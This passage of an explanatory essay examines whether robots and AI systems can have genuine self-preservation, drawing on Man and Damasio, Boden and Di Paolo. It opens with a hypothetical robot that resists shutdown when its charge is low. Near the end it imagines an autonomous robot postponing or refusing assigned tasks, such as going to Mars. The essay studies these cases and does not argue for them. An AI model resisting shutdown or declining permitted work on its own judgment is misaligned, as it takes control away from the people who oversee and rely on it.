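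However, a robot designed to meet its needs won't necessarily try to preserve itself. Suppose the robot above expects no reward, good or bad, once it is off. At 40% charge it has up to 36 points to gain by reaching a charger, so it has a reason to resist being switched off first. At 100% it has nothing to gain, and it would do slightly better to be switched off, because any work lowers its charge and recharging later won't quite make up for that. The robot would therefore resist shutdown when its charge is low but not when it is full, whereas a rabbit runs from a fox even when well fed. To make the robot resist even at full charge, a designer would have to count being off as a very large need, and the resistance would then come from the designer's choice rather than from anything batteries require.

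### Making the machine vulnerable

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Man and Damasio proposed a research programme to connect a robot's needs with real risks to the robot. They had not built such a robot, but suggested making one from soft materials with sensors throughout. A hard metal shell protects a robot so well that it need not respond to most of what happens to it. A soft skin can stretch, tear and puncture, and sensors in it can measure how bad the damage is. The robot would then learn what objects mean from what they do to its body.

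Part of the programme has since become practical. In 2022, researchers at Cornell University made a soft four-legged robot with light-carrying fibres in its body. When they punctured one of its legs, the fibres let less light through, which allowed the robot to detect the damage. The material then closed the cut on its own at room temperature. This kind of sensing and healing is useful, but the material heals whether or not the robot does anything.

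Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried something more abstract in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They trained a neural network to recognise images of digits or clothes, and set it up so that its answer for each image could raise or lower the rate at which its own artificial neurons learned. A mistake could therefore leave the network less able to learn from the next image. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

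This is a small counterexample to the claim that a program's output doesn't affect what the program is. The network's answers changed its own ability to function, a kind of dependence that defenders of the living-organisation claim say current language models lack. The network wasn't precarious in Di Paolo's full sense, because it would never have fallen apart, and the researchers decided which images were good for it.

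*Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University, describes robots built from motorised bars with magnets at the ends. The bars could crawl, join into larger shapes and take in more bars. A pyramid-shaped robot went downhill about two-thirds faster after it picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick. The robots built their bodies out of material from their surroundings, as Jonas said organisms do, but they used finished parts, whereas an animal makes its own tissue from food.

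### Whether the requirement is biological at all

How close these machines come to meeting the requirement depends on what metabolism means. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three senses in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999). In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist, which is true of any running program. In the second, it has its own supply of energy and manages its use, as a robot that recharges itself does. In the strongest, it uses the energy to build and maintain its own body, through chemical processes that keep one another in balance and have a certain complexity.

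Boden thought that life requires metabolism in the strongest sense. That rules out robots without a biochemistry and creatures that exist only in a computer. If she is right, and if only living things can have self-preservation of their own, then self-preservation requires a biological substrate, which electronics can't provide.

In a Quanta interview, Di Paolo describes a "free artifact", something made by people that would be as free as an animal. Each part of its body would depend on the other parts, and all of them would depend on exchanges with the surroundings. None of this would be guaranteed to continue. His example is a robot whose skills fade unless it practises them, but practising heats it up and may make it overheat. It can't simply rest, because it needs those skills to find energy and cool down.

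Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of activity raises such a robot's temperature by 6 degrees and its skill by 10 points, and an hour of rest lowers them by 3 degrees and 5 points. It can keep both steady by working one hour in every three. Now suppose that its skill fades by 6 points per hour of rest instead of 5. On the same schedule it loses 2 points every three hours, and if it works more to make up for this, it gradually overheats. It will have to find somewhere cooler or learn to practise in a way that produces less heat before it loses the abilities it needs to do either.

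Boden is defining life, while Di Paolo is describing what it would take for a machine to care about its survival, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Di Paolo's robot maintains its abilities and its temperature, but it doesn't seem to make its own motors, sensors or skin. Somebody else could have built its body and could supply the spare parts, so it would fail Boden's strongest test and wouldn't meet the original definition of autopoiesis. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) acknowledge that work in this tradition extends the original theory and may depart from it. If the free artifact would really have a stake in its own survival, then a system needn't literally produce itself to have one, and the living-organisation claim as usually stated is too strong.

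The remaining requirement concerns how a system's parts depend on one another and on what the system does. Living things are the only clear examples so far, but the requirement doesn't specify carbon, cells or nerves. A program can't meet it by calculating what a self-maintaining body would do, so it isn't medium-independent in the way Morse code is. The 1974 simulation repaired a membrane on a grid, but the computer would have run just as well without that membrane. The requirement could still be multiply realisable, as transport is, if more than one kind of material can form a body that wears out and keeps restoring itself.

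Ordinary electronics is a poor material for a body that must maintain itself. Nobody knows how to make a chip that regrows its own transistors, and the factories that make transistors are among the most elaborate ever built. A machine could get round this by combining durable chips with a body that needs constant upkeep. It might also grow some of its parts from living cells, which would make it partly biological but still not an animal.

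Quanta Magazine draws a stronger conclusion from Di Paolo's account. It says Hinton's argument fails because self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal. That follows only for self-preservation in Di Paolo's sense of a standing drive, not for the reasoned goal Hinton describes.

Companies have little reason to build the kind of machine Di Paolo describes. He says that if someone gave such a robot a task that might make it overheat, it might ask whether the job could wait until tomorrow. He used to ask students in his course on autonomous systems whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, because it would probably refuse to go to Mars.
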